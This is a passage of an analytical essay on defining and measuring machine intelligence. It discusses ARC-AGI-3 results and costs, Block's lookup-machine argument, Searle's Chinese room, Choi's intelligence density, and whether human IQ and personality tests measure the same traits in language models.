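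The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the environments. This means at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public environments, which are easier than the private ones. In total, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 people who tried one environment solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another.

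The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so people who gave up do not affect it. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched typical successful players on every level of every environment, which most of the people who set the baseline could not have done.

### Scores since 2025

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, while people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. A small model that a team from Nvidia had built for these puzzles won that year's competition with 24%. AI companies' general models then improved rapidly too.

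Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are back near zero and, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out, are not comparable with scores on earlier versions. At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%.

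Within six moves of starting the cd82 environment, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it could use them to copy the target. It scored zero, while eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 solved it. In another environment, Opus 4.7 passed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, because the error didn't matter there, and then got stuck on the second.

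In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the test environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

The launch scores are not strictly comparable with the September score. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the instructions, which now make it clearer that models can carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. The new wording is unlikely to explain much of the rise from under 2% to over 60%.

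### What the scores show about efficiency

A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra matched people on about 63% of the material and failed on the rest, or that it finished everything with about 26% more moves than the baseline, since 1/1.26² is about 0.63. ARC Prize's observations suggest something closer to the first, because once a leading model understands an environment, it usually needs about as many moves as a person does.

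This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people. In the runs with the other software, which preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer moves per level on average. These figures are good evidence against the view that AI systems can only learn by brute force, because they show that at least one model can learn from as little experience as people do, counting from the moment an environment starts.

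But the count begins only when the environment starts, so it leaves out the data OpenAI used to train Astra, just as it leaves out a human player's childhood experience. It also includes only moves that affect the environment, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before each move without losing points.

Cost gives some idea of this hidden effort, which is why ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows it alongside performance. Astra's run, which scored 62.7%, cost $26,098 for 55 environments, or about $475 each. People were paid about $13 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 37 times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to power a person's brain for one attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent. A fair comparison with that figure would count only Astra's electricity, because the price of using a model also covers chips, staff and profit.

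Astra cost more with no extended reasoning than at the maximum setting. It scored 35.2% and cost $49,791, nearly twice as much, presumably because it made many more moves. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and cost over $10,000, or at least $180 per environment. The cost per environment therefore rose by a factor of at most 2.6 between the two models, while the score rose by a factor of about 40. By Chollet's standard, which counts only information, Astra may be about as efficient as a person on these games. By Wang's definition, which also counts resources, people still have a large advantage, though it could shrink quickly.

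### Whether anything is new to an LLM

It is hard to show that a task is new to a model trained on much of the internet. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation did not name the test or say which number stood for which colour when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model's reasoning still used the correct colours, which strongly suggests that it had been trained on a lot of ARC data.

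Keeping the test questions private does not solve this, because a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions until almost any puzzle of that type was familiar. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. If so, high scores on those versions partly reflect achievement in Gignac and Szodorai's sense.

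The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private environments different from both the public ones and existing games. It also compared environments with each other. Two environments were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

Some evidence suggests that this worked at first. Models kept mistaking the environments for games they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout. A model that had memorised the environments would not have done so. We can be less confident about September's scores, because by then the format had been public for months. The people in San Francisco did not know what they would see, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what Astra had practised on.

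The best reply is that novelty comes in degrees. No problem is completely new to anyone, and a person who meets an unfamiliar game still recognises walls, keys and doors. Chollet's measure of generalization difficulty allows for this better than a rule that classifies every goal as either new or not new. Examiners could also write new environments after a model's training has ended and see whether its score drops. A large drop would suggest that the model had been prepared for the old environments.

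### What people bring with them

People also start with prior knowledge. An adult who learns a board game in ten attempts has spent decades watching objects move and guessing what other people want, and has probably played dozens of other games. Some of this knowledge came from evolution and much of the rest from schooling. If we count a model's training against it, we should also count this prior knowledge against people.

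Chollet's formula counts both an adult's upbringing and a model's training as part of what the system knows before the task starts, and they raise its priors only as far as they are relevant to the task. He adds that evolution can't have passed on very much, because it works slowly and can encode only long-lasting features of the world in our genes. That is plausible, but it doesn't quantify what we inherit. He recommends choosing tasks that rely only on core knowledge, so that nobody's education helps.

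ARC-AGI-3 follows this advice fairly well, but probably not perfectly. Someone who grew up with video games knows that levels get harder and that it is worth pressing every key once. A person who had never used a screen would probably need more moves, but we would not conclude that they were less intelligent. An LLM has read a great deal about games but has never seen or handled an object as a child does, so it is hard to say whether people or LLMs start with an advantage.

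### Capable but slow learners

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a system can be very capable and still learn slowly. An AI system might need millions of practice problems before it could prove theorems that have defeated every mathematician. It would seem odd to call that system less intelligent than a child who picks up card games quickly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses a similar doubt, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the everyday notion reduces to it.

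Chollet would not have to accept the odd result that the child ranks above the system. His rule for fair comparisons applies only to systems that can reach the same level of skill at the same tasks, and the child can't prove the theorems. But the rule therefore gives no answer for many of the pairs people want to compare.

It is harder to accept Chollet's related claim that a system that can already do a task before any training would score poorly on it, because it has nothing left to learn. If the list of tasks stayed fixed, a woman's score would fall towards zero as she mastered them all. Chollet could say that we should then give her tasks she hasn't mastered, as a sensible examiner would. But that means his measure describes her ability to learn and has little to do with what she already knows.

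That may be acceptable if we use one word for skill and another for efficiency in learning. Suppose two surgeons are equally good, but one needed five years of training and the other fifteen. A patient who needs a routine operation has no reason to prefer either, but a hospital about to introduce a new technique would be wise to send the first surgeon on the course.

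## The view that intelligence depends on how an answer is produced

If intelligence depends on how an answer is produced, a machine that only looks up answers in a table, like the impossibly large one Legg and Hutter describe, isn't intelligent. The dispute about such machines grew out of a proposal to judge machines by how well they perform in conversation.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered it absurd to decide whether machines can think by surveying how people use the word "think". He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. In the simpler version now called the Turing test, a judge tries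 to tell a machine from a person.

Turing treated playing the game well as enough evidence that a machine thinks, but he allowed that a machine that plays badly may still think, in a way very different from ours. A man who pretended to be a computer would also do badly, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine may have to make such mistakes on purpose to win, so success depends partly on resembling a person.

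Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. GPT-4.5 did better than he predicted in the 2025 experiment that Pothos and Widdows cite, where judges mostly took it for the human.

### Block's lookup machine

But human judges are easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist with a few simple tricks. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. The secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

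A machine's intelligence can hardly depend on how gullible the judge is. Block therefore gives his opponents a stronger definition, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. The word "capacity" lets the definition include people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid. "Intelligence" here means being able to think at all, so the definition does not rank thinkers.

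Block then argues that a machine could meet this definition without being intelligent:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, and they have a limited number of words to choose from. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite.
2. In principle, a huge team could list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. The team might base the replies on what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
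3. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them.
4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so it meets the definition.
5. But all it does is search a list, and Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
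6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

The fifth step matters most to the argument. Block rejects the objection that every machine's intelligence really belongs to its programmers. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped to form it. By contrast, when the lookup machine makes a pun, someone on the team has already thought of that exact pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he is passing each one's moves on to the other.

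Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come about by a cosmic accident, so copying can't fully explain why it lacks intelligence. In his view, the machine's processing is too simple. He admits he can't say what richer processing would consist of, but argues that a clear counterexample can refute a definition even if we have no better one.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes a similar case that people often confuse with this one. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't know that a story is about a man ordering a hamburger, or even that it is a story. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough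 for understanding.

His critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

Searle's argument covers every possible program, including one that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Block objects only to certain kinds of processing, and he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. Searle is also arguing about understanding, while Block is arguing about intelligence. If Searle's room can answer questions about stories that the writers of the rules never saw, it is solving problems. Someone who defines intelligence as problem solving can then call the room intelligent and leave open whether anything in it understands Chinese.

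### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block roughly estimates how many conversations his machine would need. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of conversations is then (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

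A smaller machine would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this machine would still need about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, replies.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. This is a good answer to someone analysing the everyday concept, but it is weaker against an explication in Carnap's sense, which only has to serve its purpose. A definition meant for comparing humans and machines does not need to cover a machine that stores 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, because nobody will ever have to compare a person with one.

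Another reply is that the machine fails once it needs a response its makers didn't store. A machine built for a one-hour test has no response for the 61st minute. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. He accepts that people could probably go on forever if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory, whereas his machine could not. But he thinks we can say this only by describing the mechanisms inside people, which would concede that process matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, so we don't need to look inside.

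The most useful reply for comparing real systems is that a compact system can't store answers to so many possible questions. Suppose we ask a computer to add pairs of random 40-digit numbers. There are about 10⁸⁰ such pairs, so if it keeps getting the sums right, it must be using a method that works for numbers it hasn't been given before. We can infer this from its answers and its size without looking inside. Oral examiners similarly ask follow-up questions to find out whether a student has learned something "parrot fashion", as Turing put it.

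This works only if the questions are varied enough. Most people ask a chatbot fairly predictable questions, and a much smaller table could answer many of them. Block suggests that such a table, with some of ELIZA's tricks added, might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble during a long test.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding to the definition a condition that a system reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replied that this is already a condition on how answers are produced, so Dennett had come to agree with him. Block also thought the condition might exclude people, since our own thinking may only postpone this exponential growth for long enough to be useful.

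### Intelligence density

In April 2026, Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposed a way to measure the difference between storing answers and working them out. He calls it intelligence density:

intelligence density = log N ÷ C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. C is the length of the system's full description, including its program and stored data. If C is measured in bits, the logarithm is to base 2.

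Choi's example is multiplication, and addition gives a similar result. A lookup table for adding one-digit numbers has 100 entries, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Each answer takes 5 bits, so C is 500. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so the density is 6.6 ÷ 500, or about 0.013.

A short program could keep this small table and add rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. Choi allows about 100 bits for these rules, which brings the program to 600 bits however long the numbers are. But a lookup table for longer numbers needs an entry for every pair.

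| Length of the numbers | Size of the table (bits) | Density of the table | Density of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 500 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 2 digits | 80,000 | 0.00017 | 0.022 |
| 3 digits | 11 million | 0.0000018 | 0.033 |
| 100 digits | about 3 × 10²⁰² | almost 0 | 1.1 |

For one-digit numbers the table scores slightly higher, because it doesn't need the extra rules. Choi therefore looks at how the density changes as the problems get longer. Choi says a system "knows" the subject if its density keeps rising without limit while its description stays the same length, and has only memorised answers if its density falls towards zero. For a version of Block's machine that handles 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Choi gets a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

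These figures count pairs of inputs, as Choi does, so 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 count separately even though they have the same answer. Counting distinct answers instead would make log N roughly half as large for long numbers, but the program's density would still rise and the table's would still fall.

A more serious problem is that the density doesn't rank people and machines usefully. Choi puts the human brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so a person adding 100-digit numbers has a density of about 7 × 10⁻¹², compared to 1.1 for the program, which can only add. Choi says that covering many subjects results in a low density in any one of them. That is reasonable, but it means that a higher density is not more intelligence in any ordinary sense.

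The formula also ignores whether the outputs are correct. Choi acknowledges that a source of truly random numbers technically meets his criterion, so correctness has to be assessed separately. He has not measured any real system, and he leaves it to future work to compare systems' densities with people's judgments of their intelligence. His proposal is more convincing as an account of how memorizing differs from generalizing than as a scale of intelligence.

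### A condition on process without a condition on material

Someone can think that process matters without thinking that intelligence requires neurons. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then find out that their minds work differently from ours. We might reason directly in English, while they first translate everything into a logical language. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. His condition rules out only one way of producing sensible replies, so it is compatible with multiple realizability.

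A brain can also fail the condition. Block describes a man with a photographic memory who recites replies that a team of brilliant philosophers wrote for him. The man has a healthy nervous system, but the conversation is no evidence that he can do philosophy. An adding program, by contrast, works out its answers whether it runs on silicon or on brass wheels. Turing made a similar point about the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. It was to be entirely mechanical but equivalent to an electronic computer, so electricity cannot be what matters.

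Even Searle allows that Martians made of different stuff might have minds. But he thinks the material must have the same causal powers as a brain, so his view is not fully substrate-neutral.

Deciding which machines a neutral condition should exclude is harder. Block also doubts the intelligence of a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. Such a computer would handle unfamiliar questions as well as the person does, so Choi's criterion gives no reason to exclude it. Block admits that this argument is incomplete, and it is much less persuasive than his argument against the lookup machine.

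### The AI effect

Critics of process-based views suspect that people will always find something wrong with a machine's methods. They can point to the AI effect, which Hofstadter described, in which people stop counting a task as "real intelligence" once a machine can do it. One popular summary, Tesler's theorem, is that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Recognising speech and reading printed text, for example, were once important problems in AI, but many people now consider them ordinary software.

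Turing had noticed something similar by 1950. He wrote that if you describe how a machine could do something, people tend to find the method "really rather base". He compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion. We strip away each function we can explain mechanically, and there may be nothing left.

The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a process can't be intelligent once we understand it. By that reasoning, humans would no longer be intelligent if neuroscientists explained how the brain works.

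But people sometimes change their minds because the earlier test was a poor one. A short chat seemed a reasonable test until ELIZA did well using a list of keywords. Deep Blue showed that chess was a poor test too. In both cases, learning how the program worked gave people good reason to expect it to fail elsewhere. Anyone could check this by typing an unusual sentence to ELIZA or trying to play draughts against Deep Blue.

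This suggests a way to tell a good objection from a standard that changes whenever a machine meets it. A critic who thinks an LLM's process is defective should name some problems that the LLM will fail to solve, before anyone tests it. If the LLM then solves them, the critic should take that as evidence against the objection. The common complaint that an LLM "only predicts the next word" does not identify any such problems.

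## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists use pattern puzzles to measure general reasoning because people who solve them also tend to reason well about other things. A machine might solve the same puzzles without being good at anything else. Researchers can check this by comparing its scores on many tasks, even if they don't know how it works inside.

### The equation behind a test score

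Psychologists often describe a score on a single test question with this equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

- X is the score.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait the question is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists usually state it in standard deviations above or below the average.
- λ is the loading, or how much the score rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation.
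- α is the intercept, which is the score we expect from someone with an average amount of the trait.
- ε is noise, including luck, tiredness and any skill that only this question needs.

Suppose people repeat a row of digits, with α equal to 7 and λ equal to 0.8. We would expect an average person to repeat 7 digits, and someone 2.5 standard deviations above average to repeat 7 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 9. Suppose a second group can see the digits on a screen while they answer, which raises their α to 9. We would expect an average member of this group to repeat 9 digits too, but an examiner who used the first group's equation would put that person 2.5 standard deviations above average, or at an IQ of about 138. If λ were zero in the second group, the examiner could not infer anything about the trait from the score.

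Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use William Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance, which requires that test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, regardless of group. A weaker version requires only that the loadings match, meaning that each item's score rises with the trait at the same rate in both groups. That is enough to compare differences within each group. To say that a member of one group has more of the trait than a member of the other, we also need matching intercepts, which are the expected item scores when the trait is at zero.

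### Digit span

The Wechsler scale includes a test called digit span, in which an examiner reads out rows of digits and the person repeats each one. The rows start at three digits and go up to nine. The test is hard because the person hears each row only once. People who can remember longer rows also tend to reason better, so it makes sense to include the test in an IQ battery.

In a digit span test, an LLM gets the digits as text that is still there when it answers, which is rather like letting a person copy them from a sheet of paper. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, tested ten models on digit span and acknowledged that some of their written versions of the tests gave the models this advantage. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) makes the same point about a different memory test, in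 which an LLM that is given the history of the task only has to use the information and no longer has to hold it in memory.

All ten models repeated nine digits, which only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can do. One of them, Google's small model Gemini Nano, could reverse only three digits, and about 98% of people that age do at least as well. Nano also failed every question that asked it to sort a mixture of letters and numbers. About 1% of people have a gap of six digits between repeating and reversing, so an examiner who heard a person repeat nine digits could reasonably expect them to reverse more than three, but that inference fails for Nano.

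Every model got the top mark, so the scores could not separate Nano from much stronger models such as GPT-4o. A harder version can separate models until they reach the top mark on that too. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* used rows of up to 1,600 digits and asked the model to pick the identical row from four options. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 67% of the 18 questions right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successors got them all right. But the harder version is a different test, and it has no human norms.

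Memory tests whose scores correlate in people can also give very different results for a model. In the n-back test, the test-taker sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* cites a study in which GPT-4's memory capacity on this test was similar to people's. GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, scored 150 on the Wechsler memory tests, higher than 99.9% of people. We would probably draw different conclusions about GPT-4's memory from the two tests.

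### From a short program to the Wechsler scale

Researchers have given intelligence tests to machines since the early days of AI. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1964 program by Thomas Evans that could solve parts of such tests.

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took 12 IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo reproduces the results. The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others, and it averaged 96. They had looked at the kinds of question in advance and written a method for each, so the program only had to recognise the kind of question. A person who scores 96 can learn a trade and look after a family, whereas the program could only answer those kinds of question. Sanghi and Dowe themselves said it was not intelligent.

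Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, nevertheless proposed IQ tests for machines in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He offered to have experts assemble a set of tests for Watson. At the first level of his challenge, programmers could see the types of test beforehand. At the second level they could not, and only a computer that passed this level could be called "truly intelligent". The second level is a good safeguard against programs like the one from 2003, which would have failed it.

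Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 that IQ tests were not suitable for machines. Hernández-Orallo later gave two main reasons. Examiners might keep switching to whichever tests machines still failed. More importantly, psychologists had spent a century studying how test questions relate to abilities, but only in people. For example, people who react faster when choosing between a few buttons tend to be more intelligent, but we have no reason to expect the same of computers.

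LLMs made the issue more pressing, because one model could attempt many kinds of question without a programmer writing a method for each. In Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures. Only about 0.1% of people have a 92-point gap between the last two. The average of the three scores is 116, which is far from all of them. The study did not report an overall IQ, because the Wechsler scale requires a processing speed score to calculate one.

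They also had to depart from the test manual. They left out the warning that the examiner would repeat a problem only once, because models kept asking for a repeat instead of answering. They kept instructions such as "Listen", to which one model replied that it was a text-based assistant and could not hear. That answer would be worrying from a person, but it reveals little about a model's memory. The human norms depend on everyone taking the test in the same way, so it is unclear how far they apply here.

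### Results on newly written questions

The 2024 scores are now out of date. *Uneven Evolution*, which has the same lead author, Isaac Galatzer-Levy, tests six Gemini models on 428 new questions and compares the results with those of several OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.4. The questions are divided into nine subtests based partly on the Wechsler scale. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the Gemini models.

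| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the meaning of a word | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Balance a set of scales, described in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balance a set of scales, shown in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Reverse a row of digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Complete a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Spot what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

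In an easy scales problem, three triangles balance three crosses, and the model has to say what balances one triangle. The written and pictured versions use the same mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with words than with pictures, so its score on the pictures understated its mathematical ability. In the equation, difficulty with pictures lowers α for the pictured version.

*Uneven Evolution* suggests that models are weak with pictures because of their architecture and that making them larger may not be enough to fix this, but its own results make this less convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 scales problems right in both versions, and the score for spotting missing details rose from 53% to 80% over the six models. Pictures were still harder overall, but models no longer failed at them almost completely, as they had in 2024.

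The vocabulary results bear more directly on invariance. The questions were meant to get harder as the words got rarer, as they would for most people, but the models found common and rare words about equally easy. If the order of difficulty differs between people and models, the questions' intercepts cannot all be the same for both. The evidence is weakened by the models' scores, which were above 95% and left little room for a difference in difficulty to show.

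The Norwegian Mensa puzzles raise a similar problem. GPT 5.4 Pro did much better with the pictures than with the written descriptions, and Claude 4.6 Opus did much better with the descriptions. Which model looks more intelligent also depends on the version used. If both versions measured only reasoning, each model should have scored about the same on both. At least one version must also depend on something else, such as how well the model reads images or how well someone described them.

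### Leaked questions

A model that has seen a question and its answer in training may get it right without reasoning. In the equation, such a question has a higher α for the model than for a person who has never seen it.

One way to check for leakage is to reword the questions without changing their meaning. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. A separate check found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions. The drop suggests that the models partly relied on familiar wording, though the new wording may also have made some questions harder. Having people answer both versions would help separate the two explanations.

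*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) proposes more direct checks for psychological questionnaires. A researcher gives the model only a questionnaire's name and an item number, and sees whether it can reproduce the item's meaning. The researcher then tests whether the model knows how the questionnaire is scored and can choose answers that produce a particular total, as a job applicant who had read the scoring manual could.

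MMLU is not an IQ test, so we should not subtract seven points from any IQ score. *Uneven Evolution* avoided exact leaks by generating new questions. But, as with the ARC puzzles, a model may still have been trained on similar questions. Detterman's second level was meant to solve this problem.

### The charge of ontological error

Sühr and colleagues object even to tests that have not leaked. They argue that treating an LLM's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what exists. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not show that the robot is dead, because a robot has no pulse.

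Psychologists make a test by defining a trait, writing questions that should depend on it, trying them out on a sample of a particular population, and keeping the ones with suitable loadings. Sühr and colleagues argue that an LLM does not belong to that population, so the loadings may be different. The trait may not even apply to it, since psychologists arrived at the trait by studying people with bodies and social lives. Until someone has checked both, they say, we should not claim that the test measures the same trait in the LLM. They want researchers to develop tests for AI systems instead, based on how those systems actually differ.

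They illustrate this with a personality questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree that they are "inventive". In a sample of 470 people, this statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in their answers. When they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6%.

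This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figures describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures describe differences between 100 runs of one model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the answers would vary with mood and mistakes, and the loadings would probably not match those found across different people either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. Using many models instead raises the problem of finding a representative sample. A public leaderboard the researchers cite listed about 4,500 models, many adapted from the same few originals.

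The word "ontological" also fits ability less well than personality. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, an LLM that solves new problems has some of it, whatever its loadings are. An IQ test could be a bad instrument for LLMs even if people and LLMs both have the ability it was made to measure, just as a clinical thermometer, made for people, can't measure the temperature of an oven.

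Sühr and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask for evidence before anyone interprets a machine's score as they would a person's. They warn that results like GPT-4's widely publicized score on the bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass, encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. A person who passes the bar exam is very unlikely to invent a case by accident, so examiners have never needed to test for it.

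### Questionnaires about personality and values

Most attempts to check whether human tests work for LLMs have used questionnaires rather than ability tests. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women to test for sexism, recommended neighbourhoods in American cities to white and Black users to test for racism, and gave advice on dilemmas to test morality.

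The models' answers were fairly consistent when Jung and colleagues reworded the statements slightly, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Scores on different questionnaires were related in roughly the way theory predicts, but they did not match the models' behaviour. On sexism and racism, models with less prejudiced scores sometimes behaved in a more prejudiced way. This may be because developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements, which would change their questionnaire answers but not the letters they write.

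Checks on personality tests given to LLMs have had mixed results. Jung and colleagues describe two studies in which the factors behind LLMs' answers did not correspond to the ones found in people. Another study found good reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models, but the models were told to play a variety of characters, and the result may depend on the choice of characters.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier study of values, the median correlation between models' questionnaire answers and their written responses to situations was only 0.04. Its own benchmark avoids this comparison by always asking models to choose between two defensible actions. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the role, topic or language changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. So a value score may be useful for ranking models even if the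 number itself means little.

These findings from questionnaires don't automatically apply to IQ tests. A model that agrees it is inventive has only described itself, so researchers need other evidence to find out whether the description is true. A correct answer to a new pattern puzzle is a small sample of the ability being tested, and a model can't produce one just by describing itself favourably. How far that success extends to other problems remains uncertain. The questionnaire studies are a good reason to test this for IQ scores too, but they don't show what the result would be.

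### A common factor among models

There is some evidence that LLMs that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the benchmark scores of hundreds of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 and that a single general factor, which Ilić and Gignac called "artificial general ability", accounted for 65.6% of the differences in scores. An earlier analysis of 29 models found an average correlation of 0.56.

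Later studies broadly agree. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that one general factor fitted the benchmarks it examined, although some pairs, such as two with mathematical questions, had more in common than that factor could explain. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one component accounted for 90% of the differences between 19 models on five benchmarks. A sixth benchmark, of difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04 with a coding test. That figure may rest on very few models, since the study included correlations based on as few as five.

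Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded that the pattern of positive correlations no longer holds once perceptual reasoning is included. But they based this largely on how low the perceptual scores were, and a low average doesn't imply a negative correlation. For the six models that took both kinds of test, their figures give a correlation of about 0.5 between verbal and perceptual scores. The correlation between working memory and perceptual scores is close to zero, but most models were near the top of the working memory scale and the bottom of the perceptual one. Six models are too few to establish whether the pattern holds.

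A general factor among LLMs need not be the same as g. If we gave a set of tests to a group that ranged from toddlers to adults, nearly all the scores would rise with age, so the general factor would mostly reflect age. LLMs likewise differ enormously in size and amount of training data. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the correlations between benchmarks might reflect little more than these differences. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with about the same amount of computing power. If some of those models still did better than others across the benchmarks, size and data could not be the whole explanation.

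Even a factor that mostly reflected model size would be an interesting discovery. A large model could have been good at law but no better than a small one at arithmetic, and it would be worth knowing why this is uncommon. The factor is also useful for prediction. With a correlation of 0.73, scores on one benchmark account for about 53% of the variance in scores on another, so a company that knows a model's scores on several benchmarks can make a reasonable guess about its score on the next one.

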